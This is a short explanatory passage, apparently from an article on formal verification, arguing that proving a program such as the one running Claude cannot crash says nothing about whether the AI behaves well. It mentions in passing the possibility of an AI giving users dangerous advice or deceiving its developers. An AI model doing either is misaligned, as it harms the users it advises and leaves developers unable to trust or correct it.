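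None of the theorems is about an AI's behaviour. Researchers could in principle apply the same method to the program that runs Claude, a far larger program that does many things at once. A successful proof would show that no prompt can crash it. But an AI can give a user dangerous advice or deceive its developers without the program crashing, and no specification like RFC 1950 defines how an AI should behave.
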